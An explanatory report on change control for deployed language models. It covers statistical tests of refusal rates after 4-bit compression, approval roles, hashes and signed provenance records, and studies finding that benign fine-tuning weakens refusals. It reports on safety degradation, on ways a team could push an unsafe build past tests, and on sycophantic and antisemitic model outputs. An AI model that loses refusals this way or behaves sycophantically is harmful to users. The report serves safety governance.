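Manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI often want to retrain the AI after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how they can get such changes approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan with the device that describes the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely impact. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need to file a new application for each change it covers. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also sets out when a modification still requires a new application.

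The FDA webinar *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale, 2025), which covered the previous version of the guidance, gave an example that closely resembles quantization. A manufacturer wants to speed up an imaging system that highlights possible cancers while a doctor examines a patient. The plan allows this if the system's sensitivity and specificity, which measure how well it recognizes diseased and healthy tissue, stay above a level set in advance. The retrained system processes images 20 per cent faster and is statistically as accurate as before, so the manufacturer can release it. The manufacturer has to apply again when it later wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

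An AI developer could apply the same rule to compression by allowing a faster, cheaper build only if its refusal rate stays above a minimum set before the test. The serving team could then no longer dismiss a four-point drop as probably noise. The main difference is that the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, whereas an AI developer would be approving its own limits.

#### Aircraft

Anyone who wants to modify a certified aircraft in the United States or the European Union needs a supplemental type certificate. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a company that adds winglets to save fuel has to test and document how they affect the aircraft's performance and safety, because the certificate covers the whole modified aircraft and not just the new part. By this standard, a serving team that quantizes an approved model has to test how quantization affects that model, even if its tool has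 worked well on others.

Aviation regulators also classify changes by their effect. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or operating characteristics. A very extensive change can require a new type certificate. Unlike the capability triggers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, these rules also cover changes that make an aircraft weaker.

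Classifying changes by their effect is harder for language models than for aircraft. Engineers can often calculate how a heavier part will affect an aircraft's balance, but nobody can yet reliably calculate from the rounding errors in a compressed model how many requests it will stop refusing. A developer therefore has to classify a change by its type, such as a new compression method, and test the model to learn the effect.

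#### Banks

Banks use statistical models for decisions such as who gets a loan. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other US regulators on 17 April 2026, replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. It keeps the idea of "effective challenge", critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organization to get it changed. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the safety team has the expertise and independence but lacks the standing.

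Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. The regulators accept that an urgent business need may sometimes justify using a model before it is validated. The bank should then tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. An AI developer could treat an emergency change the same way. The regulators also expect a bank to validate models it buys, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. The hospital is in roughly the same position as a bank that buys such a model.

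This guidance is a useful model for AI developers, but it sets no enforceable standards, even for banks, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to request information about such systems. Until the regulators do more, a bank that runs a compressed chatbot has to rely on its own general rules for managing risk.

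### The 4-bit build under change control

In the example, an engineer on the serving team would first file a request to replace the approved 16-bit model. The request would name the compression method, the calibration text, the number of bits for the weights and the cache, and the serving software. It would also give the reason, which is to use fewer chips. The company would classify this as a normal change because nobody has tested this method on this model.

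The impact analysis would then separate the parts of the safety approval that depended on the weights, such as refusals, from those that did not, such as a filter that runs as a separate program. NIST warns that changing one item in a system can affect others, and here the analysis should show that the hospital's fine-tuned model runs on the same 4-bit service. Someone would then know to test the fine-tuning and the compression together.

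The safety team would send both builds the same harmful requests, along with harmless ones to check that the compressed model hadn't started refusing everything. The team would test in the languages customers use, and on the serving software that will run the build, since simulations can miss harmful requests that the model no longer refuses. The serving team's quality scores would still help find other faults, but they can't replace this comparison.

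If the build passes and someone other than the engineer approves it, the company might switch 10 of its 100 copies of the model to 4 bits. This works well for discovering crashes, garbled text or a sudden refusal to answer ordinary questions, but it is poorly suited to discovering whether the model has stopped refusing harmful requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the company would need 6.4 million requests to see 6,400 harmful ones, and someone would still have to judge the answers.

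Rolling back to the approved model also requires the 200 chips that compression frees, so the company can't do it if it gives them up immediately. Keeping them for a week costs about $67,000, the same as delaying the release for a week of tests. Skipping the tests therefore saves no money if the company keeps the chips for that week as a precaution.

Afterwards, the company would file the prompts, the answers, the limits, the approver's name and an identifier for the exact model file. The new build then becomes the version in use, but the 16-bit model should remain the standard for later comparisons.

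### How many prompts a test needs

Any test on a limited number of prompts can miss a real decline or raise a false alarm. If the two builds answer separate, randomly chosen sets of prompts, the number each build needs is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the refusal rate of the approved model and $p_2$ is the lower rate that the company wants to be able to detect. Setting $z_\alpha$ to 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and setting $z_\beta$ to 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of catching a real decline of that size. For a fall from 95 to 90 per cent, the calculation is

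$$n = \frac{6.18 \times (0.0475 + 0.09)}{0.05^2} \approx 340$$

Detecting a fall from 95 to 94 per cent takes about 6,400 prompts per build, or 19 times as many. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so small declines take many more prompts to detect. Detecting the fall from 98 to 94 per cent in the earlier example of a High model would take about 290.

#### Using the same prompts on both builds

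Some harmful requests are blatant and almost any model refuses them, while others are borderline. If each build gets its own set, one of them may receive more borderline requests by chance and look less safe than it is. Giving both builds the same prompts removes this source of error. Only the prompts on which the builds disagree then matter, and the number needed becomes roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\left[b + c - (b-c)^2\right]}{(b-c)^2}$$

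where $b$ is the share of prompts that only the approved model refuses and $c$ is the share that only the new build refuses. Suppose compression removes refusals on 2 per cent of the prompts and adds them on 1 per cent. The refusal rate has fallen by one point, as before, but the team now needs only about 1,850 prompts instead of 6,400.

How much a team saves by testing both builds on the same prompts depends on how consistently the models answer. If the builds disagreed on about 10 per cent of the prompts, mostly by chance, the team would save nothing, and this could easily happen at a high temperature. The team can reduce this noise by setting the temperature to 0 or by asking each question several times. Since users rarely get temperature 0, it should also run part of the test at the live setting. Five answers to one prompt give less information than single answers to five different prompts,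 so the team shouldn't count them as five prompts.

#### What counts as a pass

A test may find no significant decline only because it was too small. With 50 prompts per build, a team would miss a fall from 95 to 90 per cent about three times in four. If a build passes whenever the test finds no significant decline, a serving team in a hurry has a reason to run as few prompts as possible.

It is better to require the company to show that the build has not got much worse. Drug regulators similarly require manufacturers of generic medicines to demonstrate equivalence to the original, as Williams and colleagues point out. For the 4-bit build, the company would choose the largest decline it could accept and release the build only if the results ruled out a bigger one. If both builds really refuse 95 per cent of harmful requests, ruling out a fall of five percentage points takes about 235 separate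 prompts per build, and one point takes about 5,900. Under this rule, running fewer prompts makes it harder for the build to pass.

These numbers apply to one overall refusal rate. A company that wants the same assurance for Arabic, or for questions about biology, needs that many prompts in each category. Testing more categories also makes a false alarm more likely. With ten independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, an unchanged build would fail at least one about 40 per cent of the time. The company should decide before testing which categories need their own limit.

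The AI judge that scores the answers also has to stay the same. NIST recommends putting test tools under change control, so that a change in a tool doesn't produce a false result. Judges can disagree widely about what counts as a refusal, so a developer that changed its judge between the two tests could find a large drop in refusals where there was none, or miss a real one. If the developer keeps the approved model's answers, it can judge them again alongside the changed model's answers, using the same tool for both.

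### Who decides

Under NIST's guidance, the official who authorizes a system makes the final decision on whether the risk is still acceptable after a change. At an AI developer, that would be the executive who signed the safety approval. One executive can't practically approve every routine rebuild, so the company has to delegate, but it can still make one person accountable for each type of change. The table shows how the developer in the example could do this for changes it makes itself.

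| Change | Test required | Who does the work | Who is accountable | Who must be consulted | Who can block release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the model with an approved compression method and settings | Harmful and harmless requests, with limits set in advance | Serving engineer | Head of serving | Safety team, if a result is close to a limit | Safety lead; automatic block if the build fails |
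| New compression method or fewer bits | Comparison with the approved model, including jailbreaks and all main languages | Serving engineer builds; safety team tests | Executive who signed the approval | Teams and customers whose fine-tuned models use the service | Safety lead |
| New cache format or serving software | The same comparison, run on the new software | Serving engineer builds; safety team tests | Head of serving | Safety team | Safety lead |
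| New system prompt, filter or monitor | Share of harmful answers that get through the whole system | Product engineer | Head of product | Serving and safety teams | Safety lead |
| Further training or distillation | Full safety tests, including dangerous capabilities | Training team builds; safety team tests | Executive who signed the approval | Outside testers, for the most capable models | Safety lead |
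| Emergency change | Short refusal test first; full comparison within a week | Engineer on duty | Head of serving | Safety engineer on duty | Safety engineer on duty |

If the head of serving is accountable, the person who gains from a cheaper build also has to answer for the requests it no longer refuses. That person still has a bias toward release, so the safety lead can block it. The safety lead has the opposite bias, because the safety team loses nothing by blocking a build. If the two disagree, the executive who signed the approval can overrule either of them, but should have to put the reasons in writing.

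The emergency category is easy to abuse. A sudden shortage of chips might justify quickly compressing a model to 4 bits, but a team that had known about the shortage for months could also call it an emergency. Metro State University treats a high share of emergency changes as a sign of poor planning. If emergency approvals expired after a week, someone would at least have to finish the test.

### When the service changes every week

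Engineers may object that they change the serving system too often for anyone to review each change. They might adjust the cache on Monday and update the serving software on Thursday, and a committee that meets every two weeks would hold up both. If review is too slow, teams will also be tempted to describe significant changes as maintenance.

The company can solve this by approving limits in advance, as ITIL does with standard changes and the FDA does with predetermined change control plans. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it might let a build go live without a meeting if the build uses one of two named compression methods, keeps at least 4 bits per weight, has a refusal rate within one percentage point of the approved model's and refuses at most one more harmless request in 100. Any other build would go to the safety lead.

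The test can be short. If a chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and the average answer has 500 tokens, one copy of the 4-bit build can answer 6,400 prompts in under an hour. Judging the answers takes more time, but even a full day's delay would cost about $9,600 in extra chips instead of $67,000.

Limits of this kind can still fail if the company compares each build with the one before it. Six successive drops of 0.9 points would each be acceptable, although the refusal rate would have fallen by 5.4 points in total. The FDA has a rule against similar drift. When a manufacturer seeks clearance by comparing a new device with an older one that has a change plan, it must use the older device as it was before any changes under that plan. A developer should likewise compare every build with the model that the executives approved.

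Changes that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. Paulsen and colleagues recommend that manufacturers assess each planned change individually, its effect on the others, and the cumulative effect of all of them. For an AI service, this means testing the complete configuration that users will get.

A serving team can also get an unacceptable build through testing by trying often enough. If each such build has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40 per cent. Recording failed attempts shows how often the team has tried, and using new prompts for the final test makes it harder to tune a build to the questions.

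Even a careful test measures only what its designers thought of. A limit on refusals would not have stopped OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, and a list of approved changes to weights and caches would not have covered the code update behind Grok's antisemitic posts. A company should therefore send any type of change that isn't on its list for individual review, and set new limits for each new model. Similarly, under the FDA's rules, a plan applies only to the version of the device that the agency authorized it with.

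### Evidence that change control works

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that 1.6 per cent of the changes caused an incident. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* quotes the FCA's finding that failed changes caused 7.4 per cent of all customer-facing incidents but 24 per cent of the most severe ones.

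The FCA found that changes were more successful at firms that had strong governance and risk management, firms whose arrangements had been in place for longer, and firms that released changes frequently. These are correlations, though, and well-run firms may also have good engineers, who could explain some of the success.

Approval boards have a weaker record. The boards in the FCA's review approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they considered, and some had never rejected one, even though major changes were the riskiest. Pinsent Masons puts the incident rate for major changes at 3.8 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for emergency changes. A board that approves nearly everything may still be useful, because engineers may prepare more carefully when they know that someone will question them. The FCA suggested another explanation for the high approval rates, that boards mostly coordinate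 changes, like air traffic controllers, and do little to check their quality.

*Streamlining change approval*, by the software delivery research group DORA, reports from the group's 2019 survey that approval by an outside board or a senior manager slowed delivery. The survey found no evidence that such approval reduced the share of changes that failed. It also supported the idea that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that effective change management was strongly correlated with better availability, but that sending every change to a board was not.

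The DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) group recommends that a colleague review each change and that automated tests catch faults early. The review can also satisfy rules that forbid people to approve their own work. For example, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, also abbreviated DORA, requires financial firms to separate making changes from approving them. Aquilina notes in *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* that these firms must also test material changes before deployment and be able to reverse them.

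This is a good argument against making an AI developer send every compressed build to a committee, but a weaker one for letting serving engineers approve one another's builds. In ordinary software, a change usually counts as a failure when it disrupts the service and someone has to repair it, so a build that ran perfectly but refused fewer harmful requests would probably count as a success. A colleague on the serving team would also have the same incentives as the engineer who made the build, and may know just as little about refusals. An automated refusal test, with limits set by the safety team, avoids both problems without requiring a committee review.

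None of these studies examined language models, so they can't show how many lost refusals change control would prevent. A developer could begin to answer that by publishing how many builds its refusal test had blocked and how many of those had passed every quality check.

The FCA's review also found that firms had more failures when they lacked a full view of the changes their suppliers made. A company cannot solve this problem with its own procedures. Participants in the regulator's workshops suggested contracts that state clearly how suppliers will announce changes. The hospital in the example would need such a clause to know when to retest its model.

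## Records that tie a shipped model to its safety tests

A notice that the developer has changed its model helps the hospital only if both can tell which build the notice is about. The model's name isn't enough, because all four versions in the 70-billion-parameter example may have the same name. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, warns against relying on a name alone, because names need not be unique and organizations shorten or reuse them. A safety report that identifies its subject only by name can accurately describe a model that no user receives.

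Security engineers have developed hashes, signatures, provenance records and bills of materials to deal with the same problem in ordinary software. All four can be applied to models, but none measures how a model behaves.

### Hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters calculated from the entire contents of a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the string has 64 characters however large the file is. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. If the safety team records the hash of the file it tested and the serving team records the hash of the file it runs, anyone can compare the two to check whether the files are identical. Calculating the hash of the 35 GB file of the 4-bit build takes 70 seconds at 500 MB a second.

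A hash mismatch shows that two files differ, but not by how much. Saving the approved weights in another file format changes the hash even if the model behaves exactly as before, and so does compression that removes most of the model's refusals. A new hash is a reason to look for a test report on the new file.

A match can also mislead, because the weights are only part of the configuration. Compressing the cache, for example, can remove refusals without changing any weights. Fine-tuning can also leave the original file untouched if the engineer stores the result as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the server loads alongside the model. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) argues that records should cover a model's configuration and the conditions in which it runs. In practice, the developer would have to hash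 the system prompt, the serving settings and any adapters as well as the weights.

### Digital signatures

An attacker who replaces a model on a download page can also replace the hash printed next to it. A digital signature prevents this because the publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can then check that this publisher signed this exact file.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) points out that one team generally trains a model and another deploys it, and that nothing on a public library such as Hugging Face shows that an uploaded file is what its creator intended. Maruseac and colleagues recommend signing a model during training and checking the signature whenever someone uploads it, deploys it or uses it to make another model.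 Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows a procedure in which the user names the expected signer and the program checks the signature against that identity. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the tool, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue is adopting the standard.

A valid signature on the 4-bit file proves that the developer signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the model still refuses harmful requests. The serving team could compress the model, leave it refusing half as many of these requests as before, and sign the result with the company's key. Every customer's signature check would still succeed, because the check only detects tampering and authorized staff made this change before signing.

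Signatures are more useful once a model leaves the company. If an outside host recompresses the model, the developer's signature won't match the new file, so a clinic that checks it will learn that the file isn't the developer's. If the host signs its own version, the clinic also knows whom to ask about tests. Inside the company, the safety team could use a separate key to sign the test results together with the hash of the tested file. The Coalition for Secure AI, the industry group that published *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), is working towards similar tamper-proof records about models, in addition to signed model files.

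### Build provenance

Build provenance is a record of how someone made a file, including the inputs, the tools and the system that ran them. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used specification for these records. Google (2023) proposed applying it to machine-learning models, together with Sigstore's signatures. Maruseac and colleagues list the inputs used to build a model as datasets, the model's source code, machine-learning frameworks and sometimes an earlier model.

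The provenance record for the 4-bit build would contain the hash of its 16-bit parent, which is the most important entry, along with the compression program and its version, the settings and the calibration text. Ideally the build system would write and sign this record automatically. The developer could then trace the file in use back to the approved model, which it couldn't do from a hash or signature of the 4-bit file alone. If the compression is simple rounding, someone who has the parent weights could also repeat it and compare the hashes. This check is less reliable for more elaborate methods, which can produce slightly different files on different chips.

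Provenance records depend on the honesty of whoever controls the build system. They list the steps taken to produce a model but not the effects of those steps, and the same compression method can have very different effects on different models. Knowing the method helps a safety team decide what to test, but the team still has to run the tests.

### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials is a list of a product's components. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) traces the idea to manufacturing, from which software engineers borrowed it. It is mainly useful when someone finds a flaw in a component, because a company can search its lists for every product that contains that component. If researchers discovered that a particular cache format made models stop refusing harmful requests, a developer with good lists could find all the affected builds in minutes.

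The two dominant formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software-security group OWASP. Both now cover AI, but neither was originally designed to record safety tests. SPDX's *AI* profile requires a record to state the licence of each AI package but makes fields such as the model's type and known limitations optional, according to *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*. The profile's *safetyRiskAssessment* field uses risk categories from the European Union's general product-safety rules and isn't meant for a refusal rate. The number of bits doesn't fit well in the *hyperparameter* field either, since that field is defined as covering settings chosen before training. SPDX's separate build profile would be a better place for it, since *Areas of Interest* describes that profile as covering how software is generated and transformed.

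#### Government guidance

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group set out the idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2026, it published a list of about 50 "minimum elements" in seven groups (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The list includes a hash of the model and the name of the hash method. Information about a model's parent goes into a free-text description, whose examples mention fine-tuning and distillation but not quantization. The performance measures include uptime and response time, and the security measures include resistance to manipulation. The list has no dedicated field for the number of bits, the refusal rate or the person accountable for the build, although a developer could put some of this in the free text or in a linked system card.

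Friedman and Leiserson observe that the G7 list is hard to treat as a baseline because it is voluntary. They also find some fields, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different organizations to fill in consistently.

Two rules for ordinary software would help more with the 4-bit build. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency published in July with 17 partner agencies, adds no fields specific to AI, but it calls for a new bill of materials with every new build or release. The serving team therefore couldn't reuse the one for the 16-bit model. Authors who leave a field empty should also state whether they don't know the information or are withholding it. If the entry for calibration text were blank, the hospital would at least know why.

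CISA acknowledges that a signature on a bill of materials shows who wrote it and that nobody has changed it, but not whether it is accurate or complete, which needs other checks. The agency also notes that cloud services change so often that a new document for every change could overwhelm both the provider and the customer. One of its suggestions is to let customers fetch a snapshot through the provider's programming interface. For the hospital, a snapshot each time the service's hashes changed would probably be enough.

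### A sample record for the 4-bit build

The table uses invented values to show what a complete record for the 4-bit build might contain, and it gives the closest match for each entry in the G7 list.

| Field | Entry | Closest G7 element |
|---|---|---|
| This build | SHA-256 hash 9c41…07be | Model hash value |
| Parent (the approved model) | SHA-256 hash 3fa8…d210, 16-bit weights | Model description, as free text |
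| Method | AWQ, 4 bits per weight, one step size for every 128 weights; version of the program | None |
| Calibration data | 512 passages of general web text, with their hash; no harmful requests | Dataset description and hash |
| Serving setup | vLLM with version number; 16-bit cache; hashes of the system prompt and filter settings | Infrastructure software; security controls |
| Safety test | Test SR-118, run on build 9c41…07be; 6,400 harmful prompts in four languages; hash of the prompt set; version of the AI judge | Model external references, as a link |
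| Result | Refused 94.8 per cent, compared with 95.0 for the parent; limit set in advance: a fall of one point | None |
| Accountable person | The executive who approved the 16-bit model, by name, with the date | None |
| Approval lapses | See the conditions below | None |
| Signatures | Serving team for the file, safety lead for the test result | SBOM author signature, for the record as a whole |

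The developer might decide that the approval lapses if any of these things happens:

- a hash in the record no longer matches what the server has loaded;
- someone fine-tunes the build or adds an adapter;
- the service opens in a language that the test didn't include;
- a later test or a new attack brings the refusal rate below the limit;
- six months pass without a new test.

The most important entry is the one for the safety test. It must contain the hash of the 4-bit build, because "the November safety test" could just as easily mean a test of the 16-bit model. The parent model's hash lets a reviewer confirm that the team compared the build with the model the executives approved, rather than with an intermediate version.

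A server can check the first condition every time it starts and refuse to load a build that has no current record. Without this check, engineers could still rely on the model's name. The server can also enforce the time limit, but a person has to notice that the service has opened in Arabic or that researchers have published a new attack. The record should therefore name the person who watches for such events, who could be the same executive or someone on the safety team.

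Software can fill in much of the record, so a team that changes its service every week can realistically keep it up to date. The accountable executive's name is an exception, because a program could copy it from the previous record even if the executive had not agreed to this build under the company's approval procedure, and the name would then be meaningless.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face shows how well people document derived models when they are rarely required to. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, collected the records of 2,556,240 models there on 3 February 2026 and found a recorded parent for 750,495 of them, or 29 per cent. After they removed faulty links, the family trees included 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tuned models, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 models merged from several parents.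 The 1.8 million models with no recorded parent include both originals and derived models whose makers didn't name one, and the records don't show how many there are of each.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found that some model family trees ran to almost 40 generations. Longpre and colleagues found that 7 per cent of downloads went to models that people had modified at least twice, so recording only the parent's hash would not always lead back to a tested original.

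Even where a model's parent is known, the records often don't show how someone modified the parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and for method of modification were empty. The researchers trained a program to predict the missing entries from each model's configuration file and tags. This is possible because modifications change the configuration file. Quantized models, for example, tend to gain settings that describe the quantization. With the predictions, the researchers could follow the modifications in 131,788 chains of models, up from 31,795. A predicted label is useful for research and for prompting an uploader to fill in a form, but a safety team would need the real label.

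Reading a derived model's documentation helps identify its parent model only some of the time. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a very simple program that listed the models mentioned in a derived model's card (the page that describes it) after the structured data was removed. The list included the correct parent in 54.3 per cent of 2,055 cases, nearly all of them fine-tuned models.

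#### Licences and documentation

Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that 15 per cent of the children had a different licence from their parent, usually a looser one. Google's Gemma licence prohibited certain uses and required anyone who passed the model on to include the agreement. When models derived from Gemma changed licence, they most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such terms. Someone who downloads one of these models may never learn that the original developer had prohibited a use. Longpre and colleagues found that licences with acceptable-use policies were taking a growing share of downloads from fully open ones, so there are more restrictions that modifiers could drop.

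Some of these changes may be lawful, but many look doubtful. Ajibode and colleagues judged about a third of the licence patterns they found to be incompatible, and the share barely changed when they added the predicted entries. In the most common conflict, the child model's licence allowed commercial use but the parent model's licence did not.

Almost every model in a family tree has a model card, but a parent's card is about twice as long as its child's, and roughly 30 per cent of derived models have cards that appear to be automatically generated. The people furthest from the original safety tests therefore tend to get the least information about the model they are using. These figures come from Laufer and colleagues, who could count only relationships that uploaders had recorded. Models with no recorded parent may well have worse documentation, since about a third of all models on the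 site had no card.

The map of AI companies by Cen and colleagues covers commercial supply, which Hugging Face leaves out. For example, it shows a chain from OpenAI through Microsoft's Azure service to ByteDance. The map is densest around the 36 large model providers where the search began, and it omits private deals. Someone investigating a harmful answer could use it to work out which companies to question, but would then need records like the one above from each.

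### Trade secrets and missing parents

Many of the largest commercial developers treat a model's training data and lineage as trade secrets, according to Friedman and Leiserson, so this information will often be missing for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields for it anyway and have the supplier mark each gap as a "known unknown". They also suggest that customers and governments start by requiring suppliers to know what is in their products and to answer questions about it, as the payment-card industry does with an inventory of software components. Customers would then rely on the supplier's word, but they wouldn't have to wait for everyone to agree on a standard.

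A developer has less reason to keep the sample record secret than to keep its training data secret. A hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, and a developer could publish the hash of its calibration text without publishing the text. Competitors might learn something about the developer's costs from the compression method and number of bits. But even a developer that kept those private could give the hospital the hashes of the build that passed the safety test and the build the hospital's doctors now use.

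The hospital would still have to trust the second answer, because it can't calculate the hash of a file on somebody else's server. Signing the answer would make it easier to hold the developer accountable if the answer were false, but wouldn't prove it true. Customers can partly check the answer by testing how the service behaves.

Distillation leaves an even larger gap, because the new model's file doesn't have to identify the stronger model it learned from. A hash won't help if the new model's maker doesn't name that stronger model. Wei and colleagues mention research that compares models' responses to look for undocumented relationships between them. This can provide evidence of a relationship, but the evidence is much weaker than a signed record.

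A missing record of the parent model matters less for approving a distilled model than for approving a quantized one. A distilled model always needs its own full set of safety tests, so it cannot rely on an earlier approval. The missing record becomes a problem later, when someone finds a dangerous flaw in the parent and wants to warn everyone who trained a smaller model on its answers.

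## When customers fine-tune the model

With good records, the hospital in the example would know which build its doctors use, but not how its own training affected that build's refusals. The hospital trained the model on patient letters that contain nothing dangerous, so it has no obvious reason to suspect a safety problem. Yet several research groups have found that harmless training data can make a model answer harmful requests more often. They disagree about how serious this is in current models.

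### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the model becomes more likely to give the answers in the customer's data. In the notation of *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), training reduces the quantity

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $D$ is the customer's data, $x$ is a request in it, $y$ is the answer the customer wants, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives that answer. An example with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the average, and raising the probability to 0.9 cuts this to 0.11. Every example in the hospital's data is a letter. The model's response to a request for a poison doesn't enter the formula at all, so training can succeed by its own measure while refusals decline.

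Many customers use a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only an adapter, a set of added weights that is often less than 1 per cent of the model's size. This makes training cheaper, but it can still weaken the model's refusals, because the model calculates every answer from the original weights and the adapter together.

Researchers have proposed different explanations for the damage. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats it as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. More attacks succeeded against both Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B after training on school maths, sentiment labelling or code. *When Safety Routing Breaks* proposes that fine-tuning disrupts an output-side mechanism that routes harmful requests to a refusal, which would also explain why researchers can recover lost refusals.

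Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the training procedure or the new content causes the damage to safety. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the same questions with two sets of answers, one written by people and one by the model itself. Training on the model's own answers did far less damage, and on one set of questions the model was safer after the first pass through the data than it had been before fine-tuning. The content therefore seems to matter more than the procedure. Fraser and colleagues also cite earlier work in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most harm, which could be a problem for a hospital whose letters list diagnoses and medicines.

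### What the studies found

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama. With Dolly, the shares rose from 4.5 to 23.9 per cent and from 0.6 to 12.1 per cent, respectively. Training in larger steps or smaller batches generally weakened safety further, so safety depends on customers' training settings as well as their data.

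Qi and colleagues also tried adding examples of safe refusals to the Alpaca data. With 250 of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 21.8 per cent of the requests, compared with 31.8 per cent without them. With 1,000, the figure was 22.1 per cent, so the extra examples brought no clear benefit. Neither amount restored the original model's behaviour.

These models are now obsolete, but later studies have found similar damage in newer ones. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on school maths substantially reduced the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that audio models also became less safe.

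#### Fine-tuning a model that is already compressed

Customers with little computing power often compress a model to 4 bits and then train an adapter on top of it, a method called QLoRA. Fraser and colleagues loaded Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral-7B at 4 bits and fine-tuned each on Alpaca and on Dolly. They repeated every run five times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. They then sent each model 440 harmful requests, and in every case the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more than the originals.

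After four passes through Dolly, Llama fulfilled either 73 or 82 per cent of harmful requests, depending only on the random seed. A hospital that retrains its model on the same letters with the same settings could therefore get a less safe build by chance, so it would need to test each new build.

This experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from compression. The version of Llama that trained on its own answers also ran at 4 bits and lost little safety, which suggests that compression was not the main cause. In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le (2026) attaches more importance to compression, arguing that aggressive methods such as 4-bit QLoRA can substantially weaken safety. Le proposes moving the adapter's weights back towards directions associated with safe behaviour.

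#### Evidence that the damage is often small

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), from the same Canadian research institute as the 4-bit experiment, challenge the view that fine-tuning always harms safety. They point out that earlier researchers often chose their training settings arbitrarily, while a real customer keeps the version that does the job best. They trained four models on five harmless datasets, using four LoRA settings and five passes through the data, and tested the results on 1,840 harmful requests. Safety generally fell in the first or second pass and then improved, for reasons that remain unclear.

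The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3 flagged as harmful, before fine-tuning and in the most accurate version for each of the four tasks with checkable answers.

| Model | Before | School maths | Science, with reasoning | Science, one-letter answers | Reading, true or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
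| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

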